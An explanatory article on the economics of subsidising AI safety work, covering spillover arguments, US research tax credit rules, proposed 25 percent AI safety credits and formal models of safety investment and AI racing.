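# Corrective Subsidies and Tax Credits for AI Safety Research and Safeguards

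## Corrective subsidies, tax credits and the work they would pay for

A corrective subsidy is a payment for an activity whose benefits go partly to people who do not pay for it. Governments use them for vaccination, clean energy and scientific research. Since 2025 some advocates have wanted the government to also pay part of what AI developers spend on making their systems safe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), for instance, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for this work.

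The case for a subsidy is that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, bear the whole cost of the safety work they fund but keep only some of the benefit. Rivals can copy their findings, and preventing an accident also protects people who were never their customers. Developers may therefore do less safety work than would be good for everyone.

### Externalities and the size of the payment

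Economists call a benefit to others who do not pay for it a positive externality, or spillover. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a suite of tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. The suite would cost $10 million. It would be worth $7 million to the developer, which would suffer fewer costly failures, and $9 million to everyone else. The total benefit of $16 million exceeds the cost, but the developer would lose $3 million by building the suite, so it will not do so unless someone offers a subsidy of more than that.

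More generally, let *c* be the cost, *b* the benefit to the developer, *e* the benefit to others and *s* the subsidy. The developer builds when *b* + *s* > *c*, and building is worthwhile for society when *b* + *e* > *c*. Setting *s* equal to *e* makes the two conditions the same, so the developer builds exactly when society benefits overall. Economists also call this a Pigouvian subsidy, after Arthur Pigou.

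In the example, the full corrective payment is 9, although anything above 3 would have been enough. A government that knew the developer's private figures could offer the smaller sum, but it usually doesn't know them, and a developer hoping for a larger payment has no reason to reveal them. To set the payment at 9, the government needs to know only the benefit to others. The developer will then build the suite if it costs up to 16 but not if it costs 17, which is the right decision in both cases.

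The drawback of a subsidy is its cost to the government. If the suite were worth 12 to the developer, the developer would build it without help, and a subsidy of any size would change only who bears the cost. Additionality, the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy, would then be zero.

Most tax subsidies pay a percentage of spending, because a tax authority can check an invoice more easily than it can measure a benefit to strangers. Whether the subsidy changes the developer's decision then depends on the rate. A 25 percent credit on the original suite pays 2.5, which is 0.5 too little for the developer to build it. At 31 percent, the developer goes ahead.

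The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) reports that most estimates of the spillover from research in general put the return to society at two to four times the return to the firm, with one as high as twenty times. It calculates that an efficient average credit would be 14 percent if the ratio is two and 21 percent if it is four. The current average credit is 8.2 percent.

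These figures do not apply directly to AI safety. In the Joint Economic Committee's *Putting Innovation at the Center of Pro-Growth Tax Policy* (2026), the committee's chairman, David Schweikert, points out that such estimates are based on measured economic output and miss benefits outside it. Much of the return on safety work falls outside it, since an averted disaster adds nothing to anyone's sales. The true spillover could be much larger than the general estimates, but there is no way to tell from them how much larger. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that firms racing to be first with an invention can together invest too much in research, although the positive spillovers outweigh this effect in the studies it cites. A subsidy for all AI research would help fund the race as well as the safety work.

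### Safety research, evaluations and safeguards

Safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to tell whether they do. Its best-known branches are alignment, which Americans for Responsible Innovation describes as ensuring that AI systems align with human values, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained model. An interpretability team might, for example, find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model gives an answer that its own information suggests is false. Once the team publishes its method, every rival can look for the same pattern in its own models at little cost. Users of all those models benefit, but the developer that paid for the discovery cannot charge them for it.

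The cost of safety research includes computing power as well as salaries. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among making its models more capable, learning how to make them less dangerous, and serving customers. Extra computing power for safety has to come from one of the other two uses, so a subsidy has to outweigh the lost progress or lost service to customers as well as the wage bill. These categories are less distinct in practice, and Gan allows that safety work may also advance capability.

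Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, a developer might check whether a new model gives a novice useful help in making a dangerous pathogen. The public benefits most, because it would bear the harm, though other developers can reuse the test if they have access to it. The developer also learns something useful, but it may not welcome the answer because a bad result can delay a launch.

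Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 case in which OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model to keep its lead over competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own standards for harmful persuasion. The account is second-hand and comes from a group campaigning for the subsidy, so it is weak evidence about developers in general. But it does show a difficulty with any credit based on spending. If the testers were short of time before the launch, refunding OpenAI part of their wages would have done little to give them more.

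Safeguards are the protections a developer puts around a model, including filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and security against intruders. Security is especially important for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A developer might keep the weights on isolated machines and limit how many employees can access them. The developer benefits a great deal from this, since the weights are among its most valuable property. The public also benefits, because a thief could run the stolen model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

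The split between private and public benefit varies by type of work. A developer keeps little of the value of a published interpretability method but may keep most of the value of a locked server room. A single subsidy rate could therefore be too low for the research while paying for security that the developer would have bought anyway.

### How a tax credit works

A government can pay a subsidy by sending money or by collecting less tax. If it collects less tax, the form of the tax break matters a good deal.

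A tax deduction reduces a company's taxable income, while a tax credit reduces its tax bill directly. A company with $100 million of taxable income owes $21 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. A $10 million deduction would lower that bill by $2.1 million, and a $10 million credit would lower it by the full $10 million.

Some companies owe too little tax to use a credit. Suppose a company earns a $5 million credit in a year when it owes $2 million in tax. If the credit is nonrefundable, it eliminates the bill, and the company can use the other $3 million only against taxes in other years. If it is refundable, the company receives the $3 million in cash. Texas has an 8.722 percent research credit that is refundable for entities that owe no state franchise tax, according to *Texas Legislature overhauls the franchise tax R&D credit*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. In the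 Joint Economic Committee chapter, Schweikert generally prefers nonrefundable federal credits but concedes that entrepreneurs whose ventures fail cannot deduct what they spent on research.

A credit can also be volume-based or incremental. A volume-based credit pays on all spending that qualifies under the law. An incremental credit pays only on qualifying spending above a base amount, which the law usually derives from past spending. If a company spends $100 million against a base of $80 million, a 20 percent volume-based credit costs the government $20 million and a 20 percent incremental credit costs $4 million. If the base is fixed, an extra dollar of research earns the company 20 cents under either credit, so the incremental credit gives the same incentive to expand at a fifth of the cost. But bases are seldom fixed, as the American research credit shows.

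### The present US rules

The main federal subsidy for business research is the tax credit in section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*. It covers researchers' wages, supplies, rented computer time and, in most cases, 65 percent of payments to outside contractors. Companies choose between two ways of calculating the credit.

- The regular credit is 20 percent of qualifying expenditure above a base amount. The base depends on the company's past receipts and can never be less than half of its current research spending.
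- The alternative simplified credit is 14 percent of qualifying expenditure above half of the company's average over the previous three years. A company with no such expenditure in any one of those years gets 6 percent of its current spending instead.

A company that spends $100 million this year, after averaging $60 million a year over the previous three, can claim 14 percent of $70 million under the simplified method, or $9.8 million. Under the regular method its base is at least $50 million, so it can claim at most $10 million.

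The credit for an extra dollar of research is much smaller than the headline rates. According to the Congressional Research Service, nearly all firms that use the regular credit are bound by the 50 percent rule. For them, an extra dollar of research raises the base by 50 cents, so they earn only 10 cents on it. Under the simplified method, the extra dollar earns 14 cents now but raises the base by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduces the company's credit by about 2.3 cents each year. Allowing for the delay, the Service estimates the net gain at about 8 cents. It concludes that the attempt to pay only for additional research has not worked, and that a flat credit of around 8.2 percent on all qualifying spending would cost about the same and provide about the same incentive.

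The federal credit is nonrefundable. A large company can generally use it and other business credits together to offset at most about three quarters of its income tax, and it can carry any unused credit back one year or forward up to twenty. Young firms with receipts of $5 million or less can use a limited amount of the credit against payroll tax, but a frontier developer with substantial sales is too big to qualify.

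The second provision, section 174A of the Internal Revenue Code (*Domestic research or experimental expenditures*), lets a company deduct the cost of research in the United States in the year it pays for the work. Congress added it on 4 July 2025, and it applies to tax years that begin after 31 December 2024. The IRS's procedures for the change, *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025), confirm that software development counts. From 2022 until the change, companies had to spread the deduction over five years, starting at the midpoint of the first. On $100 million of research, the first-year tax saving was $2.1 million under the old rule and is now $21 million. The total saving is the same, but the company gets it sooner.

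A company that claims the research credit must either reduce the deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a smaller credit. If the company in the example above takes its full $9.8 million credit, it loses a deduction that would have saved it about $2.1 million in tax, so its net gain is roughly $7.7 million.

Only the credit is a subsidy in the corrective sense, because it pays companies to do more research, whereas the deduction removes a tax on it. The Congressional Research Service estimates that research paid for with shareholders' money would face an effective tax rate of 27.2 percent without special treatment. Immediate deduction lowers the rate to 7.8 percent, all of it tax on the shareholders, because the corporate tax on the return falls to zero. Adding the credit lowers the rate to minus 30.3 percent.

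### Safety work under the existing code

Neither provision favours safety. To qualify for the section 41 credit, research must be aimed at a new or improved function, or better performance, reliability or quality, in a product or process. Work that makes a model more reliable and work that makes it more powerful can both qualify. The credit rate is the same for both, so it gives a developer no reason to move staff or computing power from one to the other.

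Some of the largest tax benefits for AI reward sheer scale. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Code Already Has An AI Policy* (2026) estimates a tax rate of minus 46 percent on computing equipment that the big cloud companies buy with borrowed money. Meta is also claiming the research credit for data-centre equipment, according to ITEP's *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, a critical commentary from September 2026 that relies on reporting by the *New York Times*. The IRS could still reject the claim, and Meta is already in a dispute with the agency over earlier research claims.

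As of December 2026, US law appears to have no tax credit specifically for AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation took its proposal to Republicans in March 2025, hoping to get it into that year's budget reconciliation package, as Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported. The law that Congress passed in July restored the research deduction but did not include the safety credit. Other AI tax proposals have mostly concerned worker training. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) summarises a bill, in committee since February 2026, that would give employers a credit for 30 percent of what they spend on teaching staff about AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The tax deductions in a broader AI bill that PYMNTS described are also for employers that train their staff.

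## Why developers underprovide safety work and when a subsidy helps

Frontier developers already pay for safety work without any tax credit aimed at it. A subsidy makes sense only if they do too little of it, which depends on who benefits from the work.

### The spillover argument

Much safety research is expensive to produce but cheap to reuse. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $40 million to develop, after which any developer could apply it for $1 million. If five developers used it, each would avoid $15 million in losses from failures. Together they would gain $70 million after paying to apply it, more than the research cost. But a developer that paid for all the research itself would gain only $14 million from using the method, leaving it $26 million worse off.

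That developer could try to sell the method to the other four. Selling it is hard even if the developer publishes nothing, because researchers take the idea with them when they change employers. If the developer keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay less safe. The five could also split the cost at $8 million each, which would leave each $6 million better off. But each would do better by letting the other four pay and then copying the result, so they may never reach an agreement.

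These sums leave out the harm to people who never used the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack it helped plan. Lawsuits might make the developer pay for some of this harm, but a company can lose no more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the largest accidents, and a developer thinking only of its own losses will ignore most of the damage from a catastrophe.

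In the example, one developer would go ahead alone only if the subsidy exceeded $26 million, or 65 percent of the cost. Tax credits at ordinary rates work best for projects that a developer was already close to funding, and research with very large spillovers may be far from that point.

### What the market already pays for

The argument for a subsidy is weaker where customers notice safety failures. A bank will not keep paying for a chatbot that invents account balances, so the supplier has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Suppliers have the same reason to prevent offensive answers and leaks of customer data.

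A reputation for safety can also help a company hire. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted some top engineers. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. This is evidence that safety work brings some private return, though a few career moves aren't enough to estimate its size.

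A developer's reputation depends mostly on what outsiders can see. Customers can count wrong answers, but they can't tell whether a developer has cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, because careful and careless developers have the same record if no catastrophe happens.

The commercial argument applies to frequent and visible failures and to the theft of model weights. The spillover argument applies to published research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and protection against rare disasters. Both apply in part to monitoring for misuse, because a crime that police trace to a model embarrasses its developer, but the victim usually has no connection to the company.

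Developers have some reason to work even on the second group. A disaster at one company could bring strict regulation on all of them, so each gains a little when its rivals become safer. That may help explain why they publish safety findings at all. But this gain is a small part of the total benefit, and a subsidy here should be more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen than a subsidy for work that customers already demand.

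### What developers do now

Nobody outside the companies has a full account of their safety spending, so the available measures are indirect. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)*, an online analysis from January, counts publications. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which a language model sorted by title into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share has been rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at DeepMind, but clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

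The share could fall even if Anthropic did as much safety research as before, because the company has more products to write about than it did in 2021. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a major paper, and it compares two company blogs with an index of papers. It leaves out unpublished work, including most security work.

Staff numbers are another possible measure. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimates how many people at the leading companies work on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column by Mentat, the figure was about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The summary puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. It also notes that the estimate doesn't clearly define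 a safety job, which could mean anything from alignment research to policy work.

The comparison with all employees is also misleading, because most of them are not researchers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research accounted for 12 percent of open positions at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in early March, while sales and related work accounted for 31 and 28 percent. Job advertisements are a poor guide to existing staff, but if research is a similarly small part of the workforce, 3.4 percent of all staff could be a sizeable part of the research staff.

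The AI safety field is small but growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025 (2025)* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and 500 on non-technical safety in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines how companies use their staff and money. For the summer edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, which includes companies' plans for controlling highly advanced AI, the best grade was a D+.

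These grades depend on judgement, since each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. A low grade means that a company falls short of the reviewers' standard, but they did not ask whether meeting it would be worth the cost. The factual findings are more useful here. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

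The spillover argument implies that developers will be reluctant to pause alone, because a developer that does so bears the whole loss and shares the benefit with everyone. A credit for safety spending would do little to change this, because the main loss is the developer's lead over competitors, which isn't spending it can claim a credit for.

### How much would be worth spending

Judging whether the present safety effort is too small requires an estimate of the right amount, which *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates for the United States. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. For some 340 million Americans, the total is about $34 trillion, more than any developer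 could pay in damages.

Jones then asks how much of this risk money can remove. The baseline case has four main assumptions:

- Without any effort to prevent it, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

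After ten years, an average 40-year-old has fewer years left to lose. Allowing for this and for discounting, Jones values the remaining life at about 120 times a year's GDP per head. A 1 percent risk to it is worth 1.2 years' GDP, and the removable half is worth 0.6. Call this amount *W*. If *T* is the number of years available and *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly

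*W* − 1/(*ξT*).

In the baseline, the approximation gives 0.6 − 0.2, or 40 percent of GDP, but it works only for small shares of GDP. The exact answer is 15.8 percent. Spending that much would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the approximation gives 10 percent of GDP and the exact answer is 8.3 percent.

The result depends heavily on how well the spending works. When *ξTW* is less than 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The baseline value of *ξTW* is 3, so the best amount would fall to zero if spending were only about a third as effective or the risk about a third as large. Jones ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and a wide range of values for the other main assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero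 in 33 percent.

No one has measured the effectiveness figures, and Jones doesn't claim to have. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, or over $260 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate of the field. Most of that money would have to go to computing power, security and people who do not yet work on safety, and nobody knows how much risk it would remove. Jones's calculation supports spending much more if AI carries a risk of around 1 percent and money can reduce it. It doesn't give a rate for a tax credit, because it treats society as a single decision-maker and leaves open who should pay whom.

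### Which company to subsidise

A subsidy also has to reach the company whose decision it can change. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer and several competing firms that use its system. The firms might be travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The model covers everyday errors like this and excludes catastrophic risk.

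Let *K* be the total amount of safety training behind an agency's chatbot, including the developer's contribution. The agency's avoidable losses from accidents are *bA*/*K*^*β*, and each unit of its own training costs *λ*. Here *b* is the size of the accident costs, *A* is the effect of higher costs on the agency's profit, and *β* describes how quickly training reduces accidents. One more unit of training saves *βbA*/*K*^(*β*+1). The agency keeps buying until this saving has fallen to *λ*, so it aims for a total of

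*k_m* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

If *β* is 1, a 25 percent subsidy to the agency multiplies this target by the square root of 4/3, an increase of about 15 percent. Avoidable accidents per use then fall by about 13 percent. If *β* is 2, the target rises by only 10 percent.

Suppose the agency's target is 10 units at $1 million each, and the developer's training already provides 4. The agency buys the other 6. With the subsidy and *β* equal to 1, its target rises to about 11.5, so it buys about 7.5 units. The government pays $1.9 million and the agency pays $5.7 million, slightly less than the $6 million it paid before. Most of the public money buys extra safety, and the rest replaces the agency's own spending.

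Subsidising the developer can leave the total amount of safety work unchanged. If the subsidy raises the developer's contribution from 4 units to 6, the agency cuts its own purchases from 6 to 4 and the total stays at 10. The developer's extra work adds to safety only once its contribution exceeds the agencies' whole target, at which point they buy nothing. Tsoy finds that this can happen when the developer has many customers, because one round of training serves them all.

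Even when the total stays the same, it may be cheaper for the developer to do the work once than for every agency to repeat it. But the developer has too little reason to do it, because it negotiates its fees after paying for the training and its customers keep part of the gain. Under a flat subscription with equal bargaining power, the developer gets half the gain. If its contribution also grows with the square root of the amount of training it does, it will do only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A subsidy of half its costs would raise its training to that level.

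The agencies, by contrast, buy more safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot wins customers from competitors. With enough competition, they buy more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumer benefits, although Tsoy's main measure of those benefits leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. So for everyday errors in a competitive market, the case for subsidising the firms that use AI is fairly weak unless much of the harm falls on other people.

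### Subsidies in a race

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models catastrophic risk when developers race to build an advanced AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, while a disaster harms everyone.

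In the main version, any developer can cause the disaster. If two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that both will is only 81 percent. In the other version, only the winner can cause it.

The subsidy is a discount on computing power, which a developer can use for performance or safety. It therefore resembles a general research credit more than a credit for safety alone. If the discount goes to everyone, its effect depends on *θ*, the model's measure of how much harder safety becomes as AI systems improve.

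Suppose that performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, and that safety does too at any fixed level of performance. If *θ* is 0.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both improves its odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 percent. If *θ* is 1.5, the odds worsen by 16 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work can remove. The effect changes direction when *θ* is 1. Above that value, making computing power cheaper for a group of identical developers makes disaster more likely, and making it more expensive reduces the risk.

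A large enough discount on computing power for a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one doesn't have to concentrate on performance and can use its cheap computing power for safety. Jensen and colleagues add that this may fail if the developer values performance for its own sake and would keep pursuing it even without competition.

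A moderate discount can do harm even if it goes to the more careful developer. That developer also wants to win, so it spends part of the discount on performance. Its rival falls further behind and may cut back on safety to catch up. The careful developer's extra safety may not make up for this.

If the government gives the subsidy to the less careful developer instead, that developer gets a lead and is under less pressure to take risks. The careful developer falls behind, but it is less willing to sacrifice safety to catch up, so the overall risk can be lower.

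Which developer to subsidise also depends on what "careful" means. If the careful developer is the one that expects a disaster to do more damage, Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which it is better to subsidise its rival. If it is the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve, subsidising it is better when the developers' views differ very widely and only the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer can cause one, subsidising the careful developer may not be better even when their views differ that widely.

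Whom to subsidise also depends on developers' technical strength. Jensen and colleagues compare 50 percent discounts for a leading developer, for a weaker one, and for both. When safety becomes moderately harder as performance improves, it is best to subsidise only the leader, because helping the weaker developer would make the race closer. When safety becomes much harder, it is best to subsidise neither.

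The results come from computer calculations at selected values, so the same patterns may not hold at others. The model also assumes a fixed number of developers who each make only one decision. It is stronger evidence that a badly aimed subsidy can backfire than that any particular subsidy would.

A credit for safety spending alone would avoid part of the problem because it would not directly make performance cheaper, but only if the tax authority can tell safety spending from performance spending. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the research, suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone.

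### Taxes, subsidies and new entrants

Governments could tax the harm instead of paying to prevent it. Suppose a developer causes 10 units of expected harm a year. It could remove 6 of them for at most $1 million each and $3 million in total, but each of the other 4 would cost more than $1 million to remove. A tax of $1 million per unit of harm would lead it to remove the 6 cheaper units, and so would a subsidy of $1 million per unit removed.

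The developer's profit is $10 million higher under the subsidy than under the tax. Under the tax, it pays $3 million for safeguards and $4 million to the government. Under the subsidy, it pays the same $3 million and receives $6 million. The difference is $10 million at any level of safety, so it does not affect how many units the developer removes.

A subsidy can also bring more developers into the market. Suppose a company would lose $2 million a year building frontier models without the subsidy but make $1 million with it. The company would enter only with the subsidy, and would then add 4 units of harm. If there were two developers to begin with, the subsidy would cut their total harm from 20 units to 8, but more than three newcomers would bring the total above 20 again.

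Penalties and subsidies are also equivalent at the margin in Tsoy's model. The agencies' target depends on the ratio of *b* to *λ*, so penalties that raised accident costs by a third would raise the target by 15 percent, as would a 25 percent subsidy. The penalties would reduce the developer's profits and might slow the adoption of AI or, if strict enough, drive the developer out of the market. The subsidy would increase profits at public expense.

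Whether it is better to tax unsafe development or subsidize safe development depends on whether there is too much AI development or too little. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier model by Han and others in which both policies can reduce risk, but only the tax might suppress too much innovation. In a dangerous race, though, extra competitors increase the risk. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, adding a third to a race between two lowers the chance that all of them avoid it from 81 to 73 percent.

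A modest safety credit probably would not attract many new developers. If safety made up 3.4 percent of a developer's costs, the same as its share of staff in Olson's estimate, a 25 percent credit would cut total costs by less than 1 percent. The effect would be larger if the law defined safety to include much of the ordinary work of training a model.

The government can also take back the extra profit by taxing the industry to fund the subsidy. Tsoy suggests higher taxes on companies in the supply chain, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax on chips would also make additional computing power more expensive. In the race model, this reduces risk when safety becomes much harder as performance improves.

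### Whether cheaper safety speeds up deployment

A developer that will not release a model until it meets a safety standard can release it sooner if testing and repairs cost less. This may benefit customers, who get an equally safe product earlier. But if the standard covers only some of the dangers, earlier release is a problem because it also exposes people to the remaining dangers sooner.

Cheaper safety can also lead people to use AI more. In the earlier example, a 25 percent subsidy reduced avoidable accidents per use by about 13 percent. If the agencies then used their chatbots 15 percent more, the total number of avoidable accidents would be about the same as before. Tsoy assumes that accident costs are small compared with the firms' revenue, so in the model use would increase by much less than 15 percent. It could increase more in fields such as medicine or law, where fear of errors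 may be the main reason customers don't use AI more.

In the race model, winning has value only if no disaster occurs. Making disaster less likely therefore makes winning more valuable, which gives developers a reason to spend more on performance. If safety becomes harder as performance improves, this extra spending cancels part of the original gain in safety. Jensen and colleagues do not calculate the net effect of a subsidy that pays only for safety, so their results do not show how much of the gain would remain.

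The effect of a subsidy depends on the type of safety work it funds. Tsoy's examples of safety training include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. This can make a model less toxic, but it also makes the model more useful to customers, so subsidising this training is close to subsidising the product. Tests for dangerous capabilities do less to improve the product and may delay its release. A government that wanted more safety without faster deployment would have reason to subsidise the tests at a higher rate than the training.

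## How a safety credit is calculated and what has been proposed

Two US proposals would give AI safety work its own tax credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a design in March 2025 that includes a rate and conditions. Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, have proposed a safety credit as part of a larger package of rewards and penalties. How much either credit would be worth to a developer depends on details that the proposals leave open.

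### The 25 percent credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* is a two-page memo written for Congress. It proposes a credit of 25 percent of a company's qualifying expenditure on AI security research and responsible development, in eight areas that range from alignment to data privacy. A company could claim the credit only if it met these conditions:

- It spends more on this research than it did the year before.
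- It publishes its findings, with redactions where security requires them.
- It maintains a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models.

The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on what should qualify. The credit would expire after ten years, which the group considers long enough for companies to plan their investments. The group also wants Congress to review the results as the technology changes.

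Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, describes the credit as one for developers of frontier models. It adds a requirement that the developer's public policy include if-then commitments stating what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

The publication rule directs the credit towards work with large spillovers, since rivals can use a published method. It also lets outsiders see what the public money bought. But the credit on a $10 million project is worth at most $2.5 million, so a developer that would lose more than that by publishing will keep the result secret and give up the credit.

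The rule about public policies would probably change less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies when Haykel wrote. The Future of Life Institute has since found that these companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. A developer could do the same and still have an up-to-date policy, unless the agencies set a minimum standard for the commitments it must contain.

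### A credit or an exemption

Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer, Matrix, which has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Twenty-five percent of that spending is $10 million. Haykel calls this the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, although exempt income is not the same as a credit.

A $10 million credit would save Matrix the full $10 million. An exemption of the same amount works like a deduction, so at the 21 percent tax rate it would save only $2.1 million, or 5.25 percent of what Matrix spent on the research.

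Haykel presents the exemption as one example of how to apply the credit, and the group's memo proposes a 25 percent tax credit, so a true credit is the more natural reading. An exemption would make the safety incentive worth 5.25 percent, less than the average research credit of 8.2 percent that companies can already claim for work of any kind.

An exemption also ties the incentive to the corporate tax rate. So does the deduction sketched in *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company could deduct an extra 50 percent of what it pays its safety researchers, which is worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary at a tax rate of 21 percent. If Congress cut the rate to 15 percent, the deduction would be worth 7.5 cents, even though the research would benefit other people just as much.

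Even a true credit could be worth less than 25 percent. Companies that claim the existing research credit lose part of their deduction for research costs. *Bad breaks*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, therefore gives the credit's rates as 11.1 to 15.8 percent, which is 79 percent of the statutory 14 and 20 percent. The same rule would reduce a 25 percent safety credit to 19.75 percent. Americans for Responsible Innovation does not specify whether the rule would apply.

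### What the base amount does

The requirement to spend more than last year could work in two ways. Congress could pay 25 percent of the increase alone, or 25 percent of all the company's spending once it exceeds last year's total. Haykel writes that the aim is to reward new investment instead of subsidising existing investment, which suggests the first. But the Matrix example applies the rate to all $40 million, which suggests the second.

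Suppose the credit covers only the increase in safety spending over the previous year, and a developer's spending rises every year. An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents, but it also raises next year's base by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the extra dollar earns about 2.3 cents. If the credit were also an exemption, the extra dollar would earn less than half a cent.

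A developer with flat spending could earn credits by varying how much it spends each year. It never earns a credit if it spends $40 million every year, but if it alternates between $30 million and $50 million, it earns $5 million every second year for the same total research spending.

The start and end of the scheme would also distort when developers spend. Spending in the year before the credit begins sets the first base, so developers would have a reason to postpone safety work while Congress debated the bill. In the tenth and final year, an extra dollar would earn the full 25 cents, eleven times what it would earn in the ninth year, because it would not reduce any later credit.

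The original research credit of 1981 had the same problem. It also paid 25 percent, usually on spending above the average of the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. The resulting loss of later credits reduced the benefit from 25 cents to about 4.3 cents, at a 10 percent discount rate. The Congressional Research Service recounts that critics objected to the moving average, and in 1989 Congress replaced it with a base that depended on the company's sales. A base of last year's spending would be worse than the 1981 rule, because the developer would lose the whole amount after one year instead of over three.

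If all of a developer's safety spending qualifies once it exceeds last year's total, the credit has a cliff. At a 25 percent rate, a developer that spent $40 million last year gets nothing if it spends exactly $40 million again, but just over $10 million if it spends one dollar more.

The cliff would give some developers a strong reason not to cut their research spending. A developer that wanted to cut its spending to $32 million could instead spend $40 million and collect a $10 million credit, which would leave it $2 million better off even if the extra research were worth nothing to it. But a developer that was going to spend $45 million anyway would receive $11.25 million without changing anything.

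The cliff also penalizes temporary projects. Suppose a developer spends about $40 million a year, raising its spending just enough each year to qualify, and is considering a one-off $20 million study of a new model. The study would add $5 million to this year's credit, but the developer would have to spend more than $60 million next year to qualify again. If it went back to $40 million, it would lose a $10 million credit.

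The table compares these designs for a developer whose safety spending was $20 million, $30 million and $40 million in the last three years and is $50 million this year. It assumes spending keeps rising by $10 million a year and uses a 10 percent discount rate. It leaves out any lost deduction.

| Design | Tax saved this year | Value of an extra dollar of research |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% of all spending | $12.5 million | 25 cents |
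| Exemption of income equal to 25% of all spending | $2.6 million | 5.25 cents |
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $12.5 million | 25 cents, if the developer also qualifies next year |
| 25% of the increase over last year | $2.5 million | 2.3 cents |
| 25% of spending above the three-year average, as in 1981 | $5 million | 4.3 cents |
| 14% of spending above half the three-year average, as in today's simplified credit | $4.9 million | 8.2 cents |
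| 25% of spending above a fixed $40 million | $2.5 million | 25 cents |

A credit on the increase in spending over last year gives very little incentive to spend more. A 5 percent credit on all spending would cost the same $2.5 million this year and pay 5 cents on an extra dollar, more than twice what the credit on the increase pays.

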